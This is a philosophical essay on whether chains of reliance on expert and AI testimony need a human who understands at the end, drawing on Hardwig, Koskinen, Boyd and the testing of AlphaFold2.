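# When no human understands: AI and the last expert in chains of reliance

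## Relying on experts, and the argument about the last link

Most of what anyone believes about the world came from other people. Most people know that blood circulates because they read it or a teacher told them. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives the example of asking a stranger the way to a petrol station. The driver accepts the directions without hearing how the stranger came to know them, and is usually right to. Expert advice is a harder case. The driver can check the directions by following them, but a patient who doubts a cardiologist usually lacks the training to check the advice, and might not understand the cardiologist's reasons even after hearing them.

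Cardiologists also take a good deal on the word of others. The result is a chain of reliance, in which each person accepts a claim because someone or something further along vouches for it. The last link is the person or thing that does not take the claim on another's word. Several recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry that, although these chains used to end with a human who understood the matter, some chains that run through AI do not. Their worry depends on an older account of why it is reasonable to rely on experts.

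### Hardwig's formula

The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence is his name for this condition: believing something for reasons that another person holds and that one has not examined oneself. He put its structure into a formula. Let p be some proposition, A an expert and B a layperson. Then:

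B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p.

When this holds, Hardwig argued, B has good reasons to believe p, even though B has no evidence for it. By evidence he meant roughly anything that counts towards establishing that p is true. A has such evidence, while B has evidence that A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for. Hardwig thought this a very odd sort of reason, and he gave two grounds for denying that it is evidence for p itself. First, the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has made it. Second, nobody can establish a truth just by appealing to authority, so a sound chain of appeals "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". The later argument about AI builds on that remark, but it is about understanding rather than evidence.

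Hardwig's case for deferring to experts assumes that B is in the weakest possible position. B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig's own example was relativity. He had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever reach the evidence, however hard he tried. If beliefs of this sort were irrational, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be too, and people would grow less rational as their culture learned more, which he found paradoxical. People who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would end up with crude, untested beliefs in place of tested ones. B can check up on A, but only by asking another expert, C, which adds a link to the formula: B has good reasons to think that C has good grounds for relying on A about p.

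B may still raise objections, though the experts must judge whether they are any good. B may also refuse to defer for reasons that concern A rather than p, such as A having a stake in the answer, lying, or covering for colleagues. Hardwig noticed that these personal reasons matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test A's arguments directly. He counts as an expert anyone who has carried out sustained and relevant inquiry, whether or not it reached the right answer, so B can have good reasons to believe something false.

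### One chain, from patient to statistician

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has high blood pressure and a raised risk of heart disease. Her doctor adds a second drug and advises her to get her systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) under 130 millimetres of mercury, and under 120 if she can. She follows the advice. Let p be the claim that, for people like her, aiming for below 120 instead of below 140 prevents heart attacks and strokes.

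Her reasons for believing p are that the doctor holds a licence and has treated her sensibly for years, and neither is about arteries. The doctor has read the American *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management of High Blood Pressure* (2025), or a summary of it. The guideline's panel searched from December 2023 to June 2024 for studies published since February 2015. One relevant trial is SPRINT, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial. According to *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015*, the SPRINT investigators randomly assigned 9,361 patients to a target below 120 or below 140. After a year the two groups averaged 121.4 and 136.2, and the investigators stopped the trial early, after a median of 3.26 years, because the patients with the lower target were doing better. The trial's statisticians, who held the records and compared the groups, were the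 people with evidence for p in Hardwig's sense. In full, the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons to believe that the panel has good reasons to believe that a statistician has good reasons to believe that p.

Even this example is simplified. Clinic staff took the blood pressures with an automated monitor that an engineer had designed, so for the claim that the readings are accurate, the chain continues past the statistician. A link is last only with respect to a particular claim. Chains also branch and rejoin, as in one of Hardwig's own examples, which involves five people.

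Sometimes these chains lead to experts who disagree. Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026), in a commentary that shares the guideline's title, point out that the European Society of Hypertension advised in 2023 against actively aiming below 120. On Hardwig's view, the patient can go with the better experts if she has some way of ranking them. Otherwise she must suspend belief or, if she has to act, choose on grounds she admits are not rational. He thinks she should not read up a little and settle the question herself.

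### Knowing that, and understanding why

A statistician with the whole SPRINT dataset can know that the lower target prevents heart attacks without being able to explain why. One would ask a physiologist for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates the difference with an example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. They now know the cause, but would keep asking questions until they understood how the moon's pull makes the water rise and fall.

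Many philosophers describe the understanding that is missing in terms of abilities. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills writes of "cognitive control", the ability to draw inferences from the connection between a reason and the thing it explains. Someone who merely accepts the right "because" sentence may lack this ability. Understanding in this sense is a grasp of why something is so or how it works. It comes in degrees, and people show it by explaining the thing, spotting errors and handling changed cases. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan, however, hold that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities of this sort.

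For chains of reliance, a more pressing dispute is whether one person can pass understanding to another by word of mouth. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass in the way knowledge does, since a teacher may explain diabetes well and the class may still not understand it. Stephen Grimm replies that "traffic" is a good answer when someone asks why a friend is late, and that a listener with the right background understands at once. Both could agree about the blood-pressure case. The patient hears the claim p in a single sentence, but most of the reasons why p holds are known only to people who can work with them. A patient who wants those reasons has to go back along the chain and ask someone who knows them.

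### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fitting response when each fails, which is betrayal for trust and disappointment for reliance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. People count on both alarm clocks and doctors, for example, but only the doctor can betray them. Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what it is. Baier thought it was goodwill. Her critics answer that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Inkeri Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) emphasizes responsibility instead. Trust in this strict sense means counting on an agent whom others can hold responsible, while reliance means counting on something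 to work.

Koskinen sets out and accepts the view that science needs the strict sort. Researchers cannot recheck most of their colleagues' work and often lack the skill to. They depend on those colleagues' honesty and care, and on their judgement in matters the data do not settle, such as how much risk of error to accept. The decision to stop SPRINT early was one such judgement. Relying on an instrument also involves trusting people. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers and builders, and a clinic that uses a blood-pressure monitor trusts its makers. Scientists may therefore rely on an instrument they do not understand if someone else does understand it, takes responsibility for it and deserves their trust.

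### The argument in five premises

The chain changes if the doctor instead follows a program that has learned from millions of medical records and picks each patient's target more accurately than any panel could. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that using accurate but opaque systems in high-stakes cases undermines doctors' own knowledge. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on its result, though the person may be able to learn them. Koskinen adopts a stronger notion from Paul Humphreys, in which a process is essentially opaque to people if their limits prevent them from ever knowing all those steps. Koskinen holds that many AI systems now used in science are essentially opaque even to their developers, which would leave no one who understands them as the monitor's engineer understood the monitor.

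Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A sound chain of reliance needs someone at its end who understands.
2. Past chains had such a human.
3. Some chains that run through AI have none.
4. This differs in kind from earlier dependence on experts.
5. People lose something of value as a result.

Premises 1 and 3 alone imply that some chains running through AI are unsound. Premises 2 and 4 make the situation new. Premise 5 could be true even if premise 1 were false, since a chain might give people good reasons for belief and still deprive them of something.

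Premise 1 is true only if evidence at the end of a chain is not enough. Hardwig required only evidence, and the statistician's case shows that a person can have it without understanding why the result holds. Hardwig even left open that a layperson might know, on a physicist's authority, that a quark is a fundamental particle without understanding what that means. He also offered an alternative, on which knowing requires understanding but the knower may be a community. A defender of premise 1 therefore has to show either that nobody can have the relevant evidence without understanding, or that soundness requires more than evidence. The word "someone" also needs clarifying, since it could mean one person who understands the whole matter or several who each understand a part.

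Premise 2 is a claim about history that can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, every past chain ended in a human who understood, and one well-documented exception would refute it. Koskinen comes close to this reading for scientific instruments, holding that someone in the research group or the wider community always knew how the instrument worked, or at least people assumed that someone did. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) are more guarded in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, writing that when individuals stopped performing a task, the understanding it required "usually" passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. The looser reading, which allows exceptions, is easier to defend, but it gives less support to premise 4, because a situation that people have lived with before, even rarely, is not unprecedented.

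Premise 3 requires actual cases, and it should specify whether what nobody understands is a system's output or the process by which the system reached it. A mathematician could understand a proof completely and have no idea how the machine found it. Koskinen's point about opacity concerns the process. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) is about outputs, in particular theories that predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy but that no human mind can comprehend, much as the best chess engines play moves whose basis does not translate into the concepts of human players. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings, which have passed checks that the scientific community accepts, from understood findings, which its members can also explain, defend and contest. If premise 3 is about outputs, it needs findings or decisions that people rely on but no human understands, however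 well verified they are. It also matters how long this lasts, since people may come to understand them later.

If dependence on AI differs in kind from earlier dependence, as premise 4 holds, it must have some feature that earlier dependence lacked entirely. Defenders of the premise have proposed more than one. Koskinen argues that scientists who depended on what they could not check used to depend, in the end, on agents they could trust, and now sometimes do not. Heidari and Mohseni point out that AI can take over a task without any human holding the understanding that the task used to require. They add that earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the checking and criticism by which people would otherwise catch its errors. They also treat understanding as a matter of degree, which a defender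 of premise 4 would have to reconcile with a difference in kind. *Of opaque oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, rejects the premise. It denies that dependence on AI in science raises any new problem, and offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a counterexample.

Premise 5 is true only if understanding gives people something that correct results alone do not. Heidari and Mohseni say it does, for three reasons: understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, it lets a community foresee and correct failures (including failures of the systems it relies on), and a society that cannot contest what it acts on does not govern itself. The second reason is partly a prediction, and they accept that it would matter less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims. The other two would matter just as much. The patient with high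 blood pressure never understood why her target was 120, so if a machine replaces the panel, the loss of understanding is not obviously hers. It would fall on her doctor, the medical profession, or the society that could once ask the panel why.

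## Ways a chain of reliance can end

The phrase "no human understands" covers several different situations. Take the program that picks each patient's blood-pressure target, and suppose it gives the 68-year-old woman a target of 124. Her chain of reliance could end in any of these ways:

1. One person understands the whole. A single researcher can explain why 124 is right for her, from the physiology to the program's use of the records.
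2. Someone understands each part. A physiologist can explain the arteries, a statistician the records and an engineer the program, but none of them can explain everything.
3. Understanding is recoverable. Nobody can explain the target today, but people could learn to with feasible effort, such as two years' work by a good laboratory.
4. Someone understands the method or the checker, but not the result. A statistician can explain why the trial that tested the program would have exposed bad targets, but nobody can say why hers is 124.
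5. People know only that the source is reliable. The program's patients have had fewer strokes for years, and nobody knows why.
6. Only a machine could be said to understand. The program can explain its targets, catch errors and handle changed cases, but no human can follow the explanation.
7. Nothing understands. The targets are good, and neither a person nor the program grasps why.

These endings can overlap. A hospital may know only that the program is reliable. The program itself may or may not understand the reasons, and in either case physiologists might work them out later.

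It is easy to confuse understanding a check with knowing its track record. A statistician who understands the trial can say which errors it would have caught. If nobody over 80 took part, for example, the trial is a poor guide to the right target for a 90-year-old. People who know only the track record cannot say where it stops being a guide. Mathematicians who understand a proof-checking program, but not the proof it has accepted, are in the statistician's position. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) call such results "rootless". People can check them but find them hard to teach or extend, because doing so takes tacit understanding that no human has.

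People who defer to a human expert usually have more to go on than the expert's reliability. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) points out that human experts share a framework with the people they advise, so others can partly reconstruct their reasoning, whereas many AI systems return only an output. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of such an output has no other reasoning to replace it.

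People disagree about whether a machine can understand anything. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), generative systems do not form, hold or revise beliefs, even when their answers are accurate, and have no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. That description fits a program that only produces text better than it fits the theorem-proving systems that Chuma and colleagues discuss, in which a learned network makes proposals and an exact checker rejects the ones that fail. Rejecting failures does not require understanding why the successes work, so these systems could belong under either of the last two endings.

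### Hardwig's five people

Hardwig based his main example on how large experiments work. One physics paper he looked at had 99 authors, all experimentalists. None could have revised the theory in the ways the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. He simplified this kind of cooperation to five people, A to E, and four propositions, m, n, o and p. The last column below applies his example to the blood-pressure case.

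| Person | Accepts on another's word | Contributes | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | m | A statistician knows that patients with the lower target had fewer heart attacks and strokes |
| B | – | n | A kidney specialist knows that the second drug is safe for this patient |
| C | m, from A | if m, then o | A panel member knows that, if the trial came out that way, a lower target would benefit people like her |
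| D | n, from B, and o, from C | if n and o, then p | Her doctor knows that, if both of these hold, she should take the second drug |
| E | p, from D | – | The patient |

Hardwig supposes that there is no other way to know p, and that anyone who knows p relies on the word of others for m, n and o. He rejects the conclusion that nobody knows p, because much of science would then fail to be knowledge. In his view, either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the five together know it, in which case D can say "we know that p" but not "I know that p".

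If each expert understands what they contribute, the chain ends in distributed understanding. What C and D contribute matters as much here as what A and B contribute. Someone understands m, someone understands n, and someone understands each step from m and n to p.

### Putting machines in the chain

Suppose an AI system takes A's place, goes through millions of records and reports that m. C can still explain why m supports o, and D can explain why n and o support p, so a sceptical patient would get good answers until she asked why anyone believes m. Then she would reach people who know only that the system is reliable, or someone who understands how it passed its tests. If m is an ordinary comparison of two groups, a statistician can recover the understanding by running it again on the same records. But if m is a pattern across thousands of variables, a new trial might confirm it without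 anyone understanding it.

Suppose instead that A is human and the AI system replaces C. The system receives m and reports o. The statistician can defend m and the doctor can say what follows from o, but nobody can say why a result in the trial's patients should hold for patients like this one. The experts still have all their premises but lack the argument from m to o. In one respect this is easier to fix, because people have both m and o and can look for the connection. If the system gives a reason that the panel can follow, that supplies the missing argument. But C also had to judge whether A was worth relying on. A system that simply takes m as input makes no such judgement, so A goes unvetted unless someone else does the vetting.

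If machines take the places of A, B, C and D, the patient relies on a machine that relies on other machines. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) treats this as a serious possibility. The patient can know at most that the whole arrangement is reliable. If someone outside it understands the tests it passed, the chain ends with that person. Otherwise, it ends with reliability alone. Whether any of the machines understands p is a separate question, and the number of machines doesn't settle it.

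If a machine replaces E as well, no person relies on p until somebody acts on it. Chuma and colleagues argue that knowledge that only machines exchange is at most "animal" knowledge. In virtue epistemology, this roughly means getting things right through a reliable ability, without a reflective grasp of why that ability is reliable.

### Understanding that belongs to a group

If a community can know what none of its members knows alone, perhaps it can also understand what none of them understands alone. *Group Understanding* (Boyd 2019) compares two accounts. On the deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, the group's understanding does not depend only on its members' understanding.

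Boyd argues against the deflationary account using the example of two historians who disagree about why Rome fell. One blames invasions and the other corruption, and Boyd stipulates that either cause would have been enough. Each historian therefore has some understanding of the fall. But the pair has no consistent explanation, so Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand it.

The inflationary account faces a different difficulty. Understanding involves grasping how reasons support a claim, and grasping seems to be something only individuals do. Boyd's solution is that a group grasps p and the reasons for it when the group represents them and its members rely on one another. Each member must recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal they could not reach alone. Boyd compares this to four friends pulling a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone.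 If one friend is a bodybuilder who needs no help, the grip on the rope is his rather than the group's.

Two car repair shops illustrate the conditions. Both employ good specialists in engines, brakes and alignment, but only at the first do the specialists trust and talk to each other. A car comes in with a noise caused by the brakes and the alignment together. Either shop would fix the noise, but in Boyd's view only the first understands it, because only the first could tell the owner what caused it.

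By this standard, Hardwig's five people do not automatically understand p as a group. Reliance in his chain runs in one direction, and A may have published m without knowing that someone would use it to establish p. E contributes nothing. A research team that plans its work together could meet Boyd's conditions, but strangers who cite one another might not.

In *Understanding phenomena*, Malfatti (2022) argues that a group can understand a phenomenon that none of its members understands. For Malfatti, understanding a phenomenon means reasonably endorsing an adequate theory or model of it that one can also follow. In the main example, a school's science teachers run an advice desk on climate change. They have all mastered the theory of human-caused warming and are committed to it as a group, but each of them privately rejects it. Malfatti concludes that the group understands the warming while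 the teachers do not. The example offers little help with chains that run through AI, because the teachers lack commitment to the theory, and Malfatti concedes in a note that each of them understands it. In one reply, Malfatti says the example could be changed so that the group can do things its members cannot do alone, which would make it similar to Boyd's repair shop.

Heidari and Mohseni credit Boyd with warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. Boyd puts it more mildly, saying that a group's epistemic state "cannot be completely divorced" from the states of its members. The stronger warning seems right, because a group that understands nothing about its subject could meet Boyd's two conditions. Five clerks might each operate one machine, knowing that they are working towards a diagnosis and that none of them could produce it alone. Boyd leaves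 open how a group represents its reasons, so if the contents of the machines count, the clerks meet both conditions while knowing nothing about disease. Heidari and Mohseni rule this out by requiring that the grasp be spread over human members and that the community be able to check and contest it.

In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies Boyd's account and argues that an AI system cannot be one of the members who share the grasp, because language models cannot recognise that they depend on others. If so, a group with a language model in C's place is missing a member. But this reason is weaker than it first appears. A system that asks for missing data and reports that it cannot finish without them at least behaves as though it recognised its dependence, and a human A who has never heard of p would fail the same test.

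### When nobody understands how the parts interact

In the badly run repair shop, each part of the car had a specialist who understood it, but nobody could explain the noise. Climate models raise the same problem on a much larger scale. According to *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (Yale Climate Connections, 2025), they contain over a million lines of code from dozens of subfields, and no scientist fully understands one. They combine physics equations for the transfer of mass and energy with sub-models for processes such as clouds and turbulence (O'Loughlin, 2023, *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*).

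The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg call such models "analytically impenetrable". They argue that the modules interact in such complex ways that scientists can hardly trace an error to any one of them. *Fixing High-ECS Models* discusses their view in connection with some state-of-the-art models that gave too high a figure for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It was hard to find out why. Scientists still understand some things about the whole. They routinely compare dozens of models, and a result that appears in all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

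Understanding every component is therefore not enough when the result depends on how the components act together. It was enough in Hardwig's example only because C and D knew the connecting steps. Suppose D no longer knows that n and o imply p, and has only noticed that p is usually true when n and o are. A still understands m, B understands n and C understands o, but nobody understands why p is true. A chain ends in distributed understanding only if someone understands each connection that affects the result, as well as each component. This is difficult in large systems. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Most of these may not matter, but someone has to know which ones do.

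The same difficulty arises inside a single AI system. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, describes repeating structures in deep neural networks that people might understand one at a time, though how they work together is opaque. Even when a network is small enough to inspect in full, it is not clear at first what a given unit contributes. A person can therefore see every part of a process and still not understand it.

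### Opaque to whom?

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines both opacity and essential opacity relative to an agent. Which elements of a process matter also depends on the agent, since one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, turn these definitions into logical formulas and add a third grade. Simplified, with X standing for an agent, t for a time and i for any element of the process that matters, the grades are:

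- Opaque to X at t: there is an i that X does not know at t.
- Essentially opaque to X: at every t, as long as X's nature stays the same, there is an i that X does not know.
- Fundamentally opaque: for every X, whatever its nature, and at every t, there is an i that X does not know.

On this definition, a process can be essentially opaque to someone even if the element they don't know changes from one time to the next. A programmer who could read any line of an enormous program, but could never know all of it at once, would face essential opacity. Boge and Grünke's own example is the simulation software for the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The software has around a million lines of code in several languages, written by many contributors, and Boge and Grünke think it unlikely that any human will ever review every step.

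Fundamental opacity is much rarer. Boge and Grünke test for it using Pierre-Simon Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence to which nothing would be uncertain. The demon could work through every step of the algorithms that simulations and machine learning run on, so neither is fundamentally opaque. A possible case comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which a particle has a precise velocity that no experiment could reveal.

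The argument about the last link concerns processes that are essentially opaque to every human and every group of humans, a grade of opacity between the ones on the list. Requiring fundamental opacity would be too strict, because a demon's understanding of the program would not help the patient, and plain opacity is too weak a condition, since her blood-pressure monitor already meets it. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are in practice opaque to all humans in this way, because the computations are too fast and complex for any group to reproduce or understand. He grants that there are parallels with science in which people divide the work and nobody understands all of it, but holds that the sources of the opacity are very different. Boge replies, in effect, that the depth of the opacity is not new, since makers of measuring instruments also know only up to a point how their products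 work, especially when components from several manufacturers interact.

Even essential opacity does not determine how a chain ends, because it applies to a process, and people may come to understand the result in another way. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, without anyone having to follow the old computation. Beisbart (2021) reports the common view that the workings of simulations are difficult to access, which leaves open the possibility that people could access them with enough effort.

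### Which endings count as "no human"

Premise 2, that past chains had a human who understood, and premise 3, that some AI chains have none, both depend on what "no human understands" means.

| "No human understands" means that | Past chains had such a human (premise 2) | Some AI chains have none (premise 3) |
|---|---|---|
| no one person understands the whole | False: Hardwig's physicists are an exception | Easy to show |
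| no person or group understands it now | Open to counterexample from anything people used before they understood it | Plausible for many current systems |
| no person or group could come to understand it with feasible effort | Easier to defend | Requires evidence about what people could still learn |
| no person or group understands even the check it passed | Easier to defend | Leaves out every AI result that has passed a test someone understands |

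A defender of the argument has to use one meaning throughout. Someone who cites the million-line program that no single person understands, and then says that nothing like this has happened before, has used the first row to support premise 3 and a later row to support premise 2. The meaning in the third row suits the claim that dependence on AI differs in kind (premise 4), since a gap that nobody could ever close looks more like a new condition than one that a laboratory might close in two years. That meaning is also the hardest to establish, because failing to understand something so far is weak evidence that nobody could.

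A chain in which only a machine understands is a problem for premise 1, which requires someone at the end of the chain to understand but does not say that this must be a human. If a machine can qualify, a chain that ends in one may be sound. Defenders must therefore either show that machines do not understand or add that the understanding has to be human. Heidari and Mohseni add the human requirement, arguing that understanding lets a society explain and contest what it acts on only if people have it. That is a good reason to want human understanding, but it does not show that the patient is wrong to believe her target should be 124, so it supports premise 5, about what people lose, better than it supports premise 1.

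## Whether someone must hold the reasons

Premise 1 says that a sound chain of reliance needs someone at its end who understands. A more modest requirement is that someone in the chain must at least know the claim that everyone else accepts. This requirement follows from a view that many philosophers of testimony have held, that speakers can pass on knowledge only if they have it themselves. The view fits well with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the knowledge norm of assertion, which says that people should assert only what they know. If speakers follow the norm, a hearer who believes them learns from someone who knows.

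### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, from *Learning from Words* (2008), is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution because of her religious faith. The teacher admits this, and recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. But she thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils believe her. Lackey holds that the pupils now know this. The teacher herself does not know it, because knowing something requires believing it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of a speaker's words matters more than the speaker's beliefs.

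Lackey's example weakens the older view less than it seems to, because only the teacher lacks the knowledge. She learned about *Homo erectus* from books, and the books go back to biologists who know that humans evolved and can explain how. A defender of the older view can say that the knowledge still comes from people who have it, and that the teacher only passes it on, as a postman delivers a letter he has not opened.

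Peter Graham has a version of the case that blocks this reply. On a school trip, a teacher who rejects evolution finds a fossil that proves ancient humans once lived in the area. The teacher tells the class what the fossil shows, without believing it, and the pupils seem to learn something that no human knew until then.

Even in Graham's version, though, the teacher holds the reasons. The teacher has seen the fossil, can tell what it shows and could defend the claim to a palaeontologist, and lacks only belief. This case therefore meets Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals end with someone who has the evidence. The two teachers are a problem for the view that somebody earlier in the chain must know, but not for the view that somebody must hold the reasons. Testing the second view requires a source whose reasons no human holds.

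### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI is such a source, and that science has no good account of how to depend on it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check, often because they lack the expertise.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if it rests on well-grounded trust in agents who can take responsibility.
3. Instruments are not such agents. Depending on an instrument one does not understand is acceptable only if some trustworthy person understands it and answers for it.
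4. No human can fully grasp how an essentially opaque AI system reaches its results.
5. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.
6. So depending on it does not meet the standard in step 2.

She calls the first two steps the necessary trust view, and says that most philosophers who study collaboration in science accept it. They argue that a colleague, unlike a faulty instrument, can invent data, steal ideas or make value judgements that others would reject. Peer reviewers and others in science police this, but somebody has to trust them too.

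Step 3 is about when reliance is justified, and feeling trust does not settle that. Koskinen notes that a climber may feel something like trust in a rope, but a scientist needs grounds for thinking an instrument is reliable.

Koskinen illustrates steps 4 and 5 with a small printed patch of psychedelic colours. Tom Brown and colleagues designed it in 2018 to make image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. It was not entirely clear why it worked. Koskinen says that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but that nobody is well placed to notice a subtler error of the same kind.

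Koskinen concludes that the accepted theory and actual practice do not fit together, and she looks for a way to reconcile them rather than telling scientists to stop using AI. One option is to treat a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, for which the scientist takes responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow such agents only if the human can notice when something goes wrong, which a user of an opaque classifier often cannot. Andy Clark drops that condition, because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that historians don't accept recollections without question. She argues that in science, opaque processes in a person's head do not justify a claim. The justification has to be public so that others can examine it, and it can be quite different from the thinking that first led to the claim. Scientists may have no independent justification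 to offer for a claim that comes from an opaque AI system.

She makes an exception when researchers use AI only to suggest hypotheses and then justify them by other means. This narrows the argument a good deal, to cases where the AI's output is itself the reason for accepting a claim and no one has established the claim in another way.

### How AlphaFold2 was tested

The most detailed reply to Koskinen uses the example of AlphaFold2. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, say that finding one shape by experiment takes months to years. By then, researchers had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. AlphaFold2, which Jumper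 and his colleagues built at DeepMind, takes a sequence and predicts where the protein's atoms will be.

AlphaFold2's main test was CASP14, the 14th round of a blind contest in predicting protein structures, in the summer of 2020. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, entrants typically receive the sequences and have three weeks to return predictions. The organisers also choose proteins that are harder, on average, than a random selection of recently solved structures.

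The contest had 146 entries. On 87 domains (compact sections of proteins), AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, and the next best entry's was 2.8. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each domain. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The exact error depends on what one counts, and *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives a higher figure, about 1.5 ångströms over 96 targets.

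Jumper and colleagues also compared predictions with 3,144 protein chains that researchers had added to the public database after the training data ended, leaving out those that closely resembled a structure in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms over whole chains, a measure in which mistakes in how the sections pack together count heavily. The system also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100, and across 10,795 chains these scores tracked true accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

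A later check was less flattering. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with published structures and with 102 maps of electron density from X-ray experiments. They had computed the maps without using the published structures, so that errors in those structures could not affect the comparison. The errors in the predicted backbone positions grew as the system's confidence fell:

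| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

For comparison, when experimenters crystallise the same protein in two different forms, the positions differ by a median of 0.3 ångströms. Terwilliger and his colleagues also looked at side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Among amino acids with a score above 70, 7% of the predicted side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2% between pairs of crystal structures. The predictions were no better for the amino acids that biologists had singled out in their papers, where 53 of the 733 side chains clearly contradicted the data. AlphaFold2 also did not account for drugs or other small molecules attached to a protein. Terwilliger and his colleagues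 recommend treating its predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

Its makers understand a good deal about how the system works. They designed it to use correlations in how pairs of amino acids have changed over evolution, which hold clues to the folded shape, and built in the geometrical rule that the distances between any three points must be consistent. They can remove a component and measure how much accuracy drops, and they can inspect the system's provisional shape after each of its 48 processing blocks. The right shape appeared early for one test protein, while the shape of another changed several times and settled only near the end. Some of the design came from trial and error. The team developed one way of updating the distances as a substitute for another because it needed less computation, then found that the system did best with both.

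No one can state the general rule, if there is one, that the trained network uses to get from a protein's sequence to its shape. Biologists have no such rule of their own to compare it with, though they have strong reasons to think that the sequence determines the shape, and several hypotheses about how.

### Trusting the people who did the tests

Jakob Ortmann's reply to Koskinen, *Of opaque oracles*, uses this record to reject step 3. Ortmann argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly, but do not need anyone who understands it. Ortmann still requires trust between people, but the biologist trusts those who tested the network instead of someone who can explain it, so the chain ends with people who understand the test but not the result.

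This seems right about AlphaFold2. The contest organisers knew the answers and the entrants did not, and anyone who understands that arrangement can see why a system that merely repeated its training data would have done badly. *Of opaque oracles* therefore has a counterexample to the claim that relying on an opaque instrument always requires someone who understands it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which is about simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, also accepts that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

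One drawback of testing is that people have to learn from the network's output where it fails, whereas someone who fully understood it could perhaps predict the failures. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, were still doing this work four years after the system's release. Many predictions contain long stretches with a confidence score below 70, the usual cut-off. Williams and colleagues sort these stretches into kinds, from "near-predictive" to "barbed wire", so that biologists need not treat them all alike.

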